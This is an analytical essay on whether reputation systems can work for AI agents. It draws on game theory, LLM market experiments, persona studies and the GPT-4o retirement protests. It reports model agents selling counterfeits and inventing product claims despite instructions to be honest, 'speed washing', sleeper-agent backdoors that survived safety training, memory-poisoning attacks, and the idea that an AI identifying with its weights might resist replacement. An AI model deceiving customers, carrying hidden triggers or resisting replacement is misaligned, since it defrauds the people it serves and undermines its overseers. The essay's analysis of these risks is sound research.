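How much an agent gains by starting over under a new name depends on how customers treat newcomers. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that when people can change names freely, a community has to either treat newcomers badly or put up with cheating.

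In their model, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one does, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If neither does, both get nothing. Everyone can look up a name's full history. Each round, a fraction *α* of the players leaves, and newcomers take their place.

Players can refuse to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the last round, but this only works if names are permanent. A player who can freely change names can cheat, collect a payoff of 2, and return as a stranger. The community could deter rational players by threatening to stop cooperating forever after a single offence, but then one accidental defection, or one player who cheats just to do damage, would end all cooperation.

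A sturdier arrangement makes newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers always cooperate, while veterans cheat them with probability *d*. If a fraction *α* of players leaves each round, a veteran expects to earn *d*(2 − *α*) more in the next round than a newcomer. A veteran who cheats another veteran gains 1 immediately but, with probability 1 − *α*, stays in the game and is treated as a newcomer in the next round. This deters veterans from cheating each other if *d* is at least 1 / ((1 − *α*)(2 − *α*)). If a tenth of the players leave each round, veterans have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings.

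These dues reduce the community's earnings by *α* / (2 − *α*) of what full cooperation would have earned, or about 5% in this case. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does noticeably better. This loss grows with turnover, and if more than about 38% of players leave each round, one round of dues is too little even if veterans cheat every newcomer they meet. An operator can create and delete AI agents in minutes, so turnover among them could be very high.

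In the worked example, customers would have to keep the value of a fresh start below about 11, while an established agent is worth 50. Customers can't tell an honest beginner from a returning thief, so both get the same poor terms. Established agents benefit from this even if their work is no better.

If newcomers paid an entry fee instead of dues, others could trust them at once, since cheats would have to pay again for each new name. But Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter rich players may keep poor ones out. For AI agents, a fee high enough to matter to a large company could exclude a student with one good agent.

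Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is to allow each person only one certified pseudonym per community. An intermediary checks the applicant's real identity and certifies the pseudonym with a blind signature, a cryptographic method that lets it sign the pseudonym without seeing it. The person stays anonymous but can't return under a second certified name. With AI agents, the limit would have to apply to operators, because anyone can copy a program. An operator might still get around it by borrowing other people's identities, a weakness that Friedman and Resnick acknowledge.

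### What a stake does

Friedman and Resnick mention in a footnote that newcomers could post a bond, which they would lose if they misbehaved. They thought entry fees had an advantage because a bond requires a central authority to decide who has misbehaved. Gatta and colleagues assume somebody can decide this, and study how large the stake should be.

Suppose the agent in the example has to stake 20% of its business, at a cost of 1% per period for tying up the money. The value of honesty falls from 50 to 48. Cheating now yields 50 − 20 − 10 = 20, so a fresh start would have to be worth about 31 instead of 11 for cheating to be the better choice. The next identity would have to start with 44% of the present business instead of 22%.

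With a stake above about 35%, theft would bring in less than a single period of honest work, so even an agent that cared only about the current period would have no reason to steal. A stake can therefore deter agents that would not be deterred by the loss of future customers.

Gatta and colleagues show that a higher stake also makes an agent that never cheats put less effort into its work, because effort is an investment in future business and the stake makes that business less profitable. Effort also falls as an agent's rating improves, because each further improvement brings in less extra business. It rises as the agent's record gets longer, because a good rating attracts more customers when more evidence supports it. Gatta and colleagues recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. Their proof gives only the direction of these effects, so we don't know how much quality customers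 would lose.

An expensive stake can even make cheating more tempting for the busiest agents, because it cuts their honest income in every period. When reputations change very slowly, this loss of income never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as tying up the money costs less than the fee. If it costs more, the agent loses money on honest work, and Gatta and colleagues leave that case for later research.

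Somebody also has to notice the theft. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested this in a simulated market where OpenAI's GPT-4o played ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. A good product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a bad one cost $2, so selling a bad product as a good one earned $6 instead of $4. In one version of the market, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 stake, and a buyer could pay $1 to challenge it. If *p* is the chance of a challenge, a false claim with a stake earns 6 − 8*p* on average, so honesty earns more once buyers challenge more than a quarter of the fakes.

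With stakes available, the average number of counterfeit sales per run fell from 46 to 14, and the sellers' combined profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, as they sold more good products. But the benefit depended heavily on the set-up. When sellers could also message each other and received bad financial news, there were fewer than ten counterfeit sales per run even without stakes. If the news was about a price war, stakes made little difference (8.0 counterfeit sales with them and 9.8 without). There were only five runs of each version, so the exact figures are uncertain.

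Customers can also make theft less rewarding by handing over less in advance. ERC-8183, a proposed companion to the ERC-8004 registry, holds a customer's payment until an evaluator has approved the work. If the agent in the example could then steal only 20 instead of 50, a fresh start would have to be worth about 44 for cheating to be profitable. The agent would not need to deposit anything, but everyone would have to trust the evaluator.

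### Do language models weigh future income?

The model assumes that an agent adds up its future income and acts on the total. Lei and colleagues' sellers did not behave like that, although their instructions gave maximising profit as their sole objective. Buyers had enough money to buy every product on offer, and did, so bad ratings did not reduce sales. A seller who spent its whole budget on fakes could have made $54 in a round if they all sold, compared with $16 from honest high-quality goods. Yet only about 13% of sales were counterfeit, and sellers averaged about $12 a round.

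The sellers may have been reluctant to deceive buyers or may have been protecting ratings they wrongly thought were valuable. Their instructions said a higher rating might attract more buyers. In either case, they judged the value of their reputation poorly.

When Lei and colleagues asked the sellers about hypothetical situations, the answers were much more ruthless. All of them said they would sell low-quality goods in the last round, and 63% said they would take a new identity to escape bad reviews. But the sellers' behavior in the market is better evidence, because these questions were leading. The one about identity told every seller that it had committed fraud and ruined its reputation, whether or not this was true.

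Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested whether losing business makes models more honest. They had four models write product listings for competing merchants. Customers' complaints lowered a merchant's rating, which reduced its sales. This penalty alone hardly changed how often the models invented product features. Invented claims became much rarer only when a note after each fall in the rating told the model to watch its reputation and sales and reconsider what it had been doing.

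When a version of the note stayed in the models' memory, the share of added claims that were false fell by about 60 percentage points for Gemma and Llama, which had the highest shares, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two models. Without that memory, the models went back to inventing features once their ratings recovered. Explaining in every round that false claims would reduce sales had much less effect than the note.

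Yang and colleagues conclude that the models were honest out of self-interest. The note's wording may be a simpler explanation for much of that honesty, because when the note appeared every round, models became honest even where they lost nothing by lying. Either way, the models mostly failed to act on a loss they could have predicted, whereas Gatta and colleagues' agent would have acted on it without a reminder.

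Direct tests of patience give mixed results. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found that small language models discount the future three to eight times less steeply than people do. By the usual formula, people value $100 in 100 days at about $43 today, and these models would value it at $70 to $86. Such patience would favour honesty, but the models' preference was unstable.

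The study's main model, which has four billion parameters, also had to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, when only money that arrived within one to five years would count. It picked the ten-year option about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. Leading models, such as GPT-5.4 and those in the Claude family, chose sensibly 95% to 100% of the time, so they can respect a deadline, though that is much easier than working out the value of a reputation. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested did not trade off delay against reward as standard theory prescribes.

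A reputation is worth less when an interaction is likely to end soon, and models respond to this differently. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), models from Google and OpenAI played repeated games of cooperation that could end after any round. When the chance of ending rose to 75%, Google's model always defected, as theory predicts, while OpenAI's always cooperated. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when it wasn't told which round would be the last. But neither it nor the smaller models reasoned backwards from a known last round.

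These experiments mostly used small or older models. Stronger models may behave more like the calculating agent of the theory, which would make them easier to predict but not necessarily more honest, because a model that calculated well could also identify when it would gain from theft.

### Whose payoff is it?

Gatta and colleagues attribute the choice between keeping and betraying trust to "the agent or the entity controlling it". For most of today's agents, that entity is the operator, who collects the fees, puts up the stake and opens new accounts. The operator can compare the two payoffs even if the model plans badly. If the model refuses to take part in a fraud, an operator who holds the passwords can often take the money without it.

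Models also cheat in ways their operators never wanted. Yang and colleagues' merchants, acting for a company, invented features in 63% to 80% of listings when they were under pressure to compete, even with instructions to be honest. The company would gain a few sales and then lose its good rating. Any forfeited stake would also be the company's money, so a stake could deter such a model only indirectly, by giving the company a reason to supervise the model or choose another one.

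The incentive to betray trust also depends on whether the operator is leaving the market or only retiring an AI model. An operator who plans to close the business next week has almost no future income to protect, and in the example would compare a theft of 50 with one last fee of 5. Human sellers seem to respond to this incentive. Lei and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Cabral and Hortaçsu, which found that negative feedback about eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site. Retiring an AI model need not have the same effect, because the operator can run another model behind the same account and keep collecting the fees.

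Finally, suppose an operator runs ten agents like the one in the example, each worth 50 if it stays honest. If customers don't know that the agents share an operator, one agent can steal while the other nine keep their business. If customers do know, and all leave after the first theft, the operator would give up 500 to steal 50. It could then profit only by stealing from all ten agents' customers at about the same time, before word of the first theft spread.

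## Can a track record describe an agent whose parts can be replaced?

An operator who never steals can still leave customers with a misleading record. Suppose a bookkeeping agent has done 1,000 jobs without a serious mistake, and its operator then moves it to a cheaper AI model. The name, wallet and ratings stay the same, but a different program now does the books. Gatta and colleagues' model doesn't cover this case, because in their model the agent that earned a record is always the one that continues to use it.

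Hu and colleagues consider the problem so serious that reputation can't work for language-model agents at all. This claim is much stronger than saying that ratings are noisy or easy to fake. If they are right, a customer learns nothing useful from an agent's record, even if every reviewer was honest.

### Eight conditions and four features

The argument starts from the loop between conduct, reputation and trust, which operates alongside punishment. An Uber driver whose ratings fall too low loses work, and other drivers who see this have a reason to behave better. Hu and colleagues list eight conditions that this arrangement needs and four features of AI agents that undermine those conditions.

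| Condition | What it requires | Features that undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The rated party is still there next time | Replaceable parts, cheap copies |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Replaceable parts, changeable persona |
| Iteration | The same parties meet repeatedly | Replaceable parts, changeable persona |
| Memory | Both the rated party and the community remember | Detachable memory, cheap copies |
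| Observability | Others can see what the party did, or hear of it reliably | Replaceable parts, changeable persona |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad name hurts | Detachable memory, cheap copies |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | Replaceable parts, cheap copies |
| Social learning | Others learn from seeing someone punished | Detachable memory, cheap copies |

Humans roughly meet all eight because each of us has one body, which lasts, suffers and has no duplicate. The four features of AI agents are:

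- **Replaceable parts.** An operator can change any part without telling anyone, and a single name may even cover several models that share out the work.
- **Changeable persona.** A few lines of text can alter an agent's character. Deshpande and colleagues found in 2023 that assigning a persona could make a model's output up to six times as toxic. Lu and colleagues found in 2025 that therapy-like and philosophical conversations made models drift from their usual character about seven times faster.
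- **Detachable memory.** The weights stay fixed while an agent works, so a bad experience changes nothing in them. Notes and past conversations sit in a separate store, which the operator can wipe or edit. In one attack, outsiders planted false memories with ordinary queries and succeeded 98.2% of the time.
- **Cheap copies.** An operator can delete a disgraced agent and start an identical one in seconds. A rival can also imitate a trusted model by collecting its answers, and then run the imitation under another name.

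Hu and colleagues illustrate the third feature with a "virtual jail". If an operator writes into an agent's context that it has served a sentence for misconduct, the agent may produce remorseful text and promise to do better. But it loses whatever it learned from this when the operator clears the context.

The paper's title, *Dissociative Identity*, refers to a psychiatric disorder in which one person has two or more distinct personality states, with gaps in memory between them. Courts have never settled whether to hold each state responsible separately, treat the states as symptoms, or judge the body as a whole. Hu and colleagues think agents are a harder case because agents don't even share a body. They say the comparison doesn't trivialise patients' suffering, because it concerns the difficulty of assigning responsibility rather than what the disorder feels like.

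### A record can predict without punishing

Several of the eight conditions are necessary for ratings to improve an agent's conduct, but not for them to predict it. Drivers consult ratings of car tyres, for example, although the ratings don't affect how a tyre performs. They need to know that others have tried the same tyre, that somebody recorded the results, and that the manufacturer hasn't changed the rubber since.

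Hu and colleagues answer a similar objection about online marketplaces by pointing out that goods are physically stable and that their makers are liable for defects. That reply makes sense, but it narrows the dispute, because if agents differ from goods in being less stable, an agent whose configuration stays fixed should be able to have a useful record.

For such an agent, two of the supposed defects even help. Fixed weights mean that the program that did the last thousand jobs is the program that will do the next one, whereas a human bookkeeper may have grown bored or ill. And if fifty people run identical copies, each can learn from the mistakes of the other forty-nine. (They also share any hidden flaw, so one clever attack could work on all fifty.)

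A silent change can make most of the bookkeeping agent's record useless. If the agent's true failure rate is *p* and the jobs are independent, the chance of 1,000 clean jobs in a row is (1 − *p*)^1000. This drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.3%, so a customer who sees such a record can be fairly confident that the rate is lower than that. But if the operator changed the model after job 900, and the old model's record is no evidence about the new one, only the last 100 jobs count. The customer can then rule out only failure rates above about 3%. If changes happen at random, on average once every 200 jobs, the useful part of the record averages about 200 jobs, however long the whole record gets.

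This calculation is pessimistic, because a new model usually resembles the old one in some ways. But the customer can't do even this calculation without knowing when the changes happened.

Persona drift is a smaller problem for prediction. If an agent drifts in one conversation in fifty, its past ratings already include those conversations, so the average remains a fair guide for customers who use the agent in the same way, but a poor one for customers who use it differently. For example, a clean record in bookkeeping is little evidence of how the agent would treat someone who comes to it in despair.

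The most serious threat to prediction is an agent that behaves well on small jobs and badly on large ones. Hu and colleagues call the deliberate version "speed washing", in which an agent completes many low-value transactions within hours and then exploits the resulting trust in a single high-value one. They also cite "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to behave well until a particular trigger appeared. Later safety training did not remove this behavior. A customer can learn very little from a thousand clean jobs about how an agent will respond to a trigger that none of those jobs contained.

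Hidden triggers show that a record can mislead badly, but not how often it does. A formula that the paper takes from Nowak and Sigmund's work on cooperation suggests that reputation can sustain cooperation even when people often don't know each other's reputations. This requires the chance *q* of knowing another party's reputation to exceed *c*/*b*, where *c* is the cost of helping and *b* is the benefit. If help costs 1 and brings a benefit of 5, *q* only has to exceed 20%. Wrong information is worse than none, so this threshold is too low for agents that change silently, but the formula gives no reason to expect that some unannounced changes would make all records useless.

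Better training may also make personas steadier. Hu and colleagues reply that this would address only one of the four features, and that models which keep learning on the job would remember sanctions but change their behaviour more often. The second point is a good one for prediction, because the early record of a model that learns from its mistakes gradually goes out of date, as a human colleague's does.

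### What happens when one part changes?

How well a track record still describes an agent after a replacement depends on which part the operator replaces. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook. A scheduler started each agent every 20 minutes for a week, which gave about 400 sessions per agent.

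An OpenClaw agent starts each session by reading several text files, including SOUL.md, which describes its character, and AGENTS.md, which sets its operating rules. The control agent used the default files and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the other twelve agents, four had a different SOUL.md, four had a different model, and four had different rules about memory and about acting without checking first. The team measured the length of posts and comments, and counted phrases such as "I disagree", "however" and "but" as signs of disagreement.

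| What differed from the control agent | Average words per post or comment | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control agent) | 92 | 10.8 |
| Persona file | 9 to 261 | 3.2 to 32.7 |
| Model | 96 to 216 | 13.6 to 20.2 |
| Operating rules | 66 to 93 | 4.8 to 7.0 |

A new persona file changed the average length by a factor of 28, even though the model stayed the same. This supports Hu and colleagues on one point, since anyone who knew only that these agents ran on Gemini would have had little idea how they wrote.

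But the persona files specified these differences. The file for Oracle, the agent that averaged nine words, stated that one precise sentence is better than a paragraph and banned questions, and Oracle asked none. The file for Contrarian, the most argumentative agent, described disagreement as a gift. Wilson and colleagues chose four characters to be as different as possible, so the 28-fold range reflects how extreme their files were as well as how much persona files matter in general. Four files that differed only in the agent's name would presumably have produced almost no range.

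The experiment also had only one agent in each condition, so we can't separate the effect of a setting from chance. For example, memory went with activity in fewer communities in one pair of agents and in more in another. Of the two cautious agents, Ghost, which had no memory, took part in 11 of Moltbook's communities, more than any other agent, while Sentinel, which had memory, took part in only four. Wilson and colleagues suggest that without memory Ghost formed no habits. But of the two agents free to act on their own judgement, the one without memory took part in five communities and the one with memory in eight.

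Differences in the scheduled prompts also complicate comparisons with the control agent. The control agent received a prompt to engage according to its persona file, while the four agents with new rules received a prompt to follow those rules. All four disagreed less than the control agent did, and the prompt's wording could account for some of this.

Most importantly for a track record, the team measured style, and a terse bookkeeper may make as many mistakes as a talkative one. To learn what a rating predicts, researchers would have to run several copies of each configuration on jobs with checkable answers, replace one part, and see how well the old error rates predicted the new ones. If error rates depended mainly on the model, most of the record would still apply after a change of persona, and customers could worry less about the text files.

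In this experiment the agents could not edit their own persona files, but other OpenClaw agents can edit theirs. The default file includes an instruction for the agent to tell its user if it changes the file, but nothing about telling customers.

### Where does the AI draw the line around itself?

Even if every part stays the same, a sentence about what the agent is may change how it acts. *The Artificial Self*, a 2026 paper by Douglas and colleagues, examines this by giving models different accounts of their own identity. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists the six that it distinguishes. An AI might identify with:

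- its weights;
- a single instance, such as one conversation;
- the collective of instances running at the same time;
- the lineage of successive model versions;
- its character;
- the whole system, including its tools, memory and surroundings.

Douglas and colleagues argue that what an AI tries to protect depends on what it identifies with. An AI that identifies with its weights has a reason to resist their replacement, while one that identifies with its lineage may see the same replacement as growing up. Hu and colleagues report that, in Douglas and colleagues' experiments, changing what models identified with affected their behaviour as much as changing their goals did. A model's description of itself also shifted with what the interviewer seemed to expect.

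An operator could therefore change an agent's conduct with a short edit that no customer would notice. The edit might also change how much the agent cares about its ratings. An agent that identifies with its persona has the persona's future to protect, but one that identifies with a single conversation has no future income to lose and, in Gatta and colleagues' model, would give next month's business no weight. This is a guess about how the two lines of research fit together, and it would be easy to test by giving the same AI model each identity in a market with ratings.

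Models accept some identities more readily than others. In one experiment, Douglas and colleagues gave a model an identity and asked it to rate switching to various others. Models consistently gave low ratings to an option that contradicted itself. A LessWrong post, *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, describes a larger version with five models, six contradictory identities and 4,200 trials. Averaged over the trials, every coherent identity was rated higher than its contradictory counterpart. But when the system prompt gave a model a contradictory identity, the model tended to favor it. In 36 of 48 set-ups, the assigned identity got the highest average rating of all the options.

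Much of this came from the two weaker models, GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, which preferred whatever identity they had in every set-up. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions, but sometimes explained them away as productive tensions. These are questionnaire ratings, so they may not carry over to behavior. If they do, the operator's text strongly influences what an agent takes itself to be, though less so in more capable models.

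Douglas and colleagues want developers to help AI systems form coherent and cooperative pictures of themselves. Hu and colleagues object that a coherent persona is still not a self. The difference hardly matters for prediction, since a customer who wants accurate bookkeeping can rely on a steady persona just as well as on a steady self.

*This Is So Claude!* discusses another philosophical account, which ties an AI system's identity to how trustworthy it is in each context, whatever it consists of physically. On that view, the bookkeeping agent survives a change of model if it stays equally reliable. Customers do care about reliability, but they can't use this test to decide whether to trust an old record, because they would first have to know that the agent's reliability hadn't changed. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) allows two systems to realise the same functional self while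 remaining separate candidates for moral concern. Ratings need a similar distinction, because one copy's record can help predict how another will behave, even though we wouldn't blame the second copy for what the first one did.

### Binding the record to the configuration

Hu and colleagues would stop asking whether an agent deserves trust and instead limit what it can do. They call these limits harnesses, and describe three mechanisms:

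- **Configuration binding** uses cryptography to tie an agent's identity to its exact model, instructions, tools and memory. Any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. With a zero-knowledge proof, an operator could show that the configuration was unchanged without revealing it.
- **Monitoring** compares the agent's actions with its declared specification as it works, and looks for sudden changes in its habits.
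- **Automatic intervention** restricts or stops an agent that deviates.

For the bookkeeping agent, this could mean a program that blocks any payment to an account the client hasn't approved. The rule protects the client equally well whichever model is running, and the client doesn't need a track record to rely on it. The client still needs some evidence of past work to judge whether the agent will classify expenses correctly.

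The first mechanism, resetting a reputation when the configuration changes, makes sense only if an unchanged configuration can have a reputation worth keeping. It is harder to decide which changes should count. An agent's memory grows with every job, so a strict rule would reset the record every time, but a rule that ignored memory would miss the false memories that worry Hu and colleagues. They doubt that an identity could realistically reflect every change, down to the text in the model's context, and they leave open how fine-grained the binding should be.

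Monitoring an agent may also intrude on its clients' privacy. Hu and colleagues argue that agents have no privacy interests of the relevant kind, and that a monitor would check compliance rather than the content of people's dealings. But somebody may have to look at a client's books to find out whether an agent has kept them properly.

### Firms replace their parts too

Companies are the strongest counterexample. A bank can replace every clerk, manager and shareholder over fifty years and still have a reputation that customers sensibly rely on. Hu and colleagues reply that a corporate reputation ultimately rests on people with bodies, because shareholders lose money, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs.

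That explains why the people currently in a firm care about its name, but not why people who will soon leave should care what happens to the name afterwards. The economist David Kreps offered an answer in a 1984 talk in Japan, later published in English as *Corporate culture and economic theory* (Kreps, 1990). Study notes titled *Kreps (1990)* (2016) give a numerical version of his model.

A customer decides whether to trust a seller. Without trust, both get nothing. If the customer trusts the seller and the seller honours that trust, each gets 1. If the seller abuses it, the seller gets 2 and the customer loses 1. A seller who meets each customer only once would abuse trust, so nobody should trust them. If a seller stays in business forever and nobody would trust them again after one abuse, they can get 2 once by abusing trust or 1 in every period by honouring it. With the discount factor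 *β* from the last section, honouring trust is worth 1 / (1 − *β*), which is at least 2 if *β* is at least one half.

Now suppose that each seller stays for only one period but can buy a business name at price *p* and sell it afterwards. An unblemished name sells for the same price, and a name with one abuse on record is worthless. An honest seller earns −*p* + 1 + *p* = 1, and a dishonest one earns 2 − *p*, so honesty is more profitable when *p* is greater than 1. The reputation belongs to the name, which outlasts every seller. The name's resale value works like the stakes in the last section.

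The study notes also list the model's weak points. The mechanism works only if everyone expects it to. If customers expect abuse, nobody trusts anyone, names are worth nothing and the expectation proves correct. Honest conduct also never improves a name, whereas in a real market it does. Kreps therefore shows only that a name can carry a reputation while the people behind it come and go.

A valuable name gives a new owner a motive to behave well, but the owner also has to know what good behaviour would be. In Kreps's account, corporate culture supplies principles for situations that contracts can't anticipate. Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, explains that employees can use these principles to judge whether a boss has acted fairly in such situations. Culture includes the principles and the way a firm teaches them to new people, and it gives the firm an identity that survives changes of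 staff.

AI developers already write documents of this kind. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written constitution, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that ranks the company's rules above those of operators and users. Hu and colleagues point to such documents as evidence that an AI has no real self, only a text that people can revise and copy. But people can also revise a company's principles, and in Kreps's account this doesn't prevent the company from having a reputation. An AI's reputation depends on whether each new model really learns the principles and whether outsiders can tell when it breaks them.

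### Can a developer or an operator carry the reputation?

A firm's record may describe its checks rather than its people. *Ownership structure, organizational reform and corporate reputations* (Noe, Rebello and Rietz, 2014) uses the example of Lululemon, a Canadian maker of sports clothes. In 2013 customers found that its yoga trousers became see-through when stretched, because factory managers had bought poor fabric. Customers had never heard of these managers, so replacing them couldn't restore confidence. The board's press release described a new system of factory oversight and didn't mention the dismissals or the chief executive's departure.

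Noe and colleagues build a model on this idea in which a firm's controls are either secure or insecure, and customers can judge the controls only by the quality of the goods. Suppose customers start out thinking both equally likely, and a manager under insecure controls always cuts corners but still produces good work 80% of the time. After ten good results in a row, customers should be about 90% sure the controls are secure. If a new manager then takes over, customers have no reason to revise that belief.

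An operator could earn the same kind of reputation by testing each new model on old jobs, having a person check large payments, and going back to the old model when errors rise. The bookkeeping agent's record would then partly reflect these checks, and that part would still be relevant after a change of model. Replacements would even make the record more informative, because a record that stays clean through several of them shows more about how the operator handles a change than a thousand clean jobs with one model.

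This evidence builds up slowly. After five changes without problems, a customer can rule out only that more than about 45% of changes cause problems. Publishing the date of each change next to the ratings would at least let customers count the changes, and it would be far simpler than proving the whole configuration with cryptography.

A company with a hundred bookkeepers usually replaces them a few at a time, and the experienced ones train and correct the new ones. Changing an agent's model, however, is like replacing all hundred at once with identical newcomers. An operator could copy the company's method by giving the new model a tenth of the jobs at first and having the old model check its work.

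When a reputation is easy to repair, the incentive to be careful can also weaken. Noe and colleagues find that when a firm can restore its reputation through reforms, owners who manage the firm themselves have less reason to protect it. Many small operators own and manage their firms. If customers forgave every failure once the operator announced a new model, the operator would have little to lose from failures.

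A developer changes models much less often than a typical operator completes jobs, but each change affects a very large number of agents. A customer can use the developer's reputation to learn something about any agent that runs on its models. That reputation can't cover the persona file, tools or memory, which the operator controls. The persona files on Moltbook show how much difference these can make, at least to style. To judge whether the bookkeeping agent is reliable, a customer would ideally have track records for both the developer and the operator.

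Hu and colleagues accept that holding operators responsible works today, when most agents have an identifiable operator. They expect it to fail as agents hire other agents in long chains, where the person blamed may understand little of what happened, and to fail completely for agents that fund themselves and answer to nobody. They favourably discuss one response, the "algorithmic corporation" proposed by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name, so it would have something to lose however often its models changed.

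## Do users trust a brand, a model version or a character?

How much of an agent's standing survives a change depends on what people had come to trust. When the bookkeeping agent's operator switches to a cheaper model, the agent's old record may stop predicting its work, but its customers may stay anyway. Some won't notice the switch, and others chose the agent because of the company behind it and never cared which model it used. Customers who liked the old model may leave even if the new one is better.

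Users might trust a brand such as OpenAI or ChatGPT, a particular model version, or the character they talk to. Which one they trust would affect how they behave when the brand, version or character changes.

| What happens | If users trust the brand | If they trust the model version | If they trust the character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company puts a new model behind the same name | They stay | They ask for the old model back, or leave | They stay if the character behaves as before |
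| The character moves to another company's model | They hesitate, unless they trust the new company too | They lose interest | They follow it |
| A scandal disgraces the brand | They leave, even if the model hasn't changed | They stay while the model is available | They stay, or take the character elsewhere |

Habit can look like trust in a brand, since people who never open the settings menu will use whatever model the company makes the default. Attachment, meaning fondness for an AI and distress at losing it, can also look like trust. Most of the evidence is about attachment rather than reliance, which means acting on what the AI produces at some risk to oneself. Either can occur without the other. A lonely user may adore a chatbot but never use it for a tax return, and an accountant may use one every day despite finding its manner irritating.

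### The two removals of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days (Wu 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). It had a warm and agreeable manner. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it flatter people too much.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The company, the website and the name ChatGPT had all stayed the same, so the complaint suggests that the student was attached to the version or the character rather than mainly trusting the brand.

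OpenAI gave in about 24 hours later, according to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*. It brought GPT-4o back only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes.

Subscribers who selected GPT-4o could still get a reply from GPT-5 if they wrote about something distressing. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, whichever model the user had chosen. Users reacted strongly when this began. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who explained in late September that the system switched models one message at a time and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

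Some users apparently noticed this before Turley explained it, which suggests they could tell the models apart. But we don't know how often users blamed the new system for a reply that GPT-4o had written.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*, but this time OpenAI went ahead. Developers could still pay to use a November 2024 version through OpenAI's API, but on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that had followed ChatGPT's updates. The name GPT-4o had covered several models, and the one still on sale was not the one most protesters had last talked to.

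### Who wanted it back, and why?

Researchers have mostly studied the protest by collecting posts and sorting them by content. Lai used all 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, and two researchers read each one. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion. About 13%, including the 6% that expressed both, described practical dependence, such as that of a creative business that had learned how to get the best from the model. Most posts (59%) fitted none of the study's ten categories.

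*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) found attachment in 78% of 74 Japanese posts and 38% of 76 English ones from the first 48 hours after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. It attributes the gap to a Japanese tendency to define the self through relationships, which seems a lot to conclude from 150 posts. Nearly a third of the English posts went into an "other" category, often because they were memes or in-jokes. People may joke about a loss they feel keenly, so the English figure may understate attachment.

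Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu had GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sort them. Some 22,879 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could count towards two reasons:

- 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the relationship.
- 31% mentioned its conversational style or the quality of its replies.
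- 29% appealed to users' rights or fair treatment.
- 28% complained that no other model was an adequate replacement.
- 11% mentioned personalised help or a shared history of work.

Wu has only partly checked this sorting. One person recoded the reasons in 200 posts and agreed moderately well with the majority label from five AI models, but nobody has yet checked the other categories this way. The share of relationship reasons also depends on the denominator, and is only 15% of all posts clear enough to classify.

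These studies explain why people protested, but they can't show how many users felt the same, because someone who preferred GPT-5 had no reason to post #keep4o. The posts also came from fairly few people, and one very active protester could be counted dozens of times. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged about ten posts each.

OpenAI's reputation also suffered among these users. The most common theme in Wu's data, at 15% of posts, was how OpenAI had responded and whether people could still trust it. A user in Lai's sample called the model's removal a "really great way to lose our trust forever". These users took the loss of the model as evidence against the company, whereas users who trusted only the brand would have taken OpenAI's word that GPT-5 was better.

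Lai also thinks the lack of choice turned private grief into a public campaign. Among posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% made demands about rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no language about lost choice. But only 31 posts used such words, and people who say a software update was forced on them are probably already thinking about their rights.

### A tenth of one per cent

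When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It gave no absolute number, but 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

The percentage probably understates how many people liked the model, because free users couldn't choose it. If one user in twenty had a subscription, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. Anyone who used GPT-4o once a week would also be missing from the count on the other six days.

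Few people change models by hand even when they would benefit. Before GPT-5, only 7% of Plus subscribers used a reasoning model on a given day, although they could pick one from a menu, according to figures from Altman quoted by Willison (2025). Once ChatGPT began to choose for them, the share rose to 24%. So staying with the default doesn't show that a user preferred it. Someone grieving for GPT-4o would surely have opened the menu, though, so the 0.1% figure is a better guide to how many users were devoted to it than to how many mildly preferred it.

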